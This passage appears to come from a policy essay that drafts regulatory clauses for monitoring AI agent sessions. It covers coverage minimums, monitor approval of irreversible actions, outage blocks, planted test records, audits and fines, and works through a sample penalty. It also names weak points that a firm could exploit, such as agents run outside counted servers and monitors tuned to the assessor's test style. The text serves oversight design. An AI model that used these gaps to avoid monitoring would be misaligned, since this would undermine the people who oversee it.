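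2. *Fraction.* "Coverage is the number of sessions examined in time, divided by all sessions that began that month according to the servers that run the model."

Server counts stop the firm from calculating coverage as a share of its own monitoring log. They fail if engineers run agents on machines outside the main system, because neither the monitor nor the server count includes those agents.

3. *Minimum for each class.* "The firm must examine at least 99% of sessions each month in each of three classes: customers' agents, internal agents, and tests or training with tools. For public conversations, it must publish its own minimum and meet it."

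Separate minimums for conversations and agents prevent a firm from meeting the requirement by monitoring millions of conversations while leaving an agent unmonitored. Letting the firm choose its own minimum for conversations reduces the legal risk of compelled monitoring, but a firm worried about enforcement may publish a very low number.

4. *Delay.* "A monitor must approve any irreversible action by an agent before it takes place. It must examine the full session within one hour of its end."

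A late review can't restore a deleted backup. The word "irreversible" is the clause's weak point, because a firm under commercial pressure will read it narrowly. The regulator should therefore publish a list of actions that always count as irreversible, such as deleting backups, sending money and changing access rights.

5. *Outages.* "If no monitor has worked for a class of agents for five minutes, the firm must block irreversible actions in that class, except those on a list filed in advance. It must examine the stored sessions within 24 hours of the monitor's return. A substitution rule supplies unfavourable values for sessions it cannot recover."

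The block makes the firm bear the cost of an outage as it happens. Over time, the list of exceptions will probably grow until the block affects very little, so each addition should require the regulator's approval.

6. *Tests.* "Every quarter, an outside assessor must insert at least 250 varied harmful records into each class of agent sessions, and the firm must publish how many reached a reviewer and how many the reviewer escalated. The firm must escalate at least half of the blatant cases."

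Without this part, a monitor that detects nothing could satisfy all the other parts. The firm may learn to recognise the assessor's style of test, and its results will then improve without it getting better at detecting real harm.

7. *Verification.* "The firm must reconcile its monitoring log with its server and billing counts every month. An outside reviewer must draw 1,000 sessions at random from each class after the firm has fixed its records, and count any session the firm cannot produce as unexamined, except that a stored result is enough for sessions under zero data retention. A named executive must sign the report and list the checks they made."

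The random draw tests records that the firm can no longer alter, but it won't reveal a session that is missing from every count. A reviewer whom the firm selects and pays also has a reason not to press too hard, so the regulator should assign the reviewer.

8. *Penalties.* "For each class below its minimum, the firm must pay four times what it saved or $1,000 for each missing session, whichever is greater. It pays only what it saved if it reports the gap within 72 hours of finding it and before any inquiry, and fixes the cause within 30 days. This reduction does not apply to deliberate gaps, false records, or a second gap with the same cause within a year. The number of harmful sessions found does not affect the penalty."

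A fine of four times the saving is enough to deter a firm if the regulator detects more than one gap in four. If verification is weak and the regulator detects only 5% of gaps, the fine would have to be more than 20 times the saving.

In the monthly report given earlier, the invented firm examined 97% of its 60,000 internal agent sessions and 80% of its 15,000 tests with tools. This left it 1,200 sessions short of the minimum in the first class and 2,850 short in the second. The fine would be $1,000 for each missing session, or $4.05 million in total, unless four times the firm's saving was more. If both gaps were accidental and the firm had reported them in time, it would repay only the saving. The penalty clause is most likely to fail because of a dispute over whether a gap was accidental, especially the 31 hours in which the firm ran tests with tools and no monitor. The firm should have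 to keep a record of who changed the monitor's settings and why, and lose the reduction if it can't produce one.
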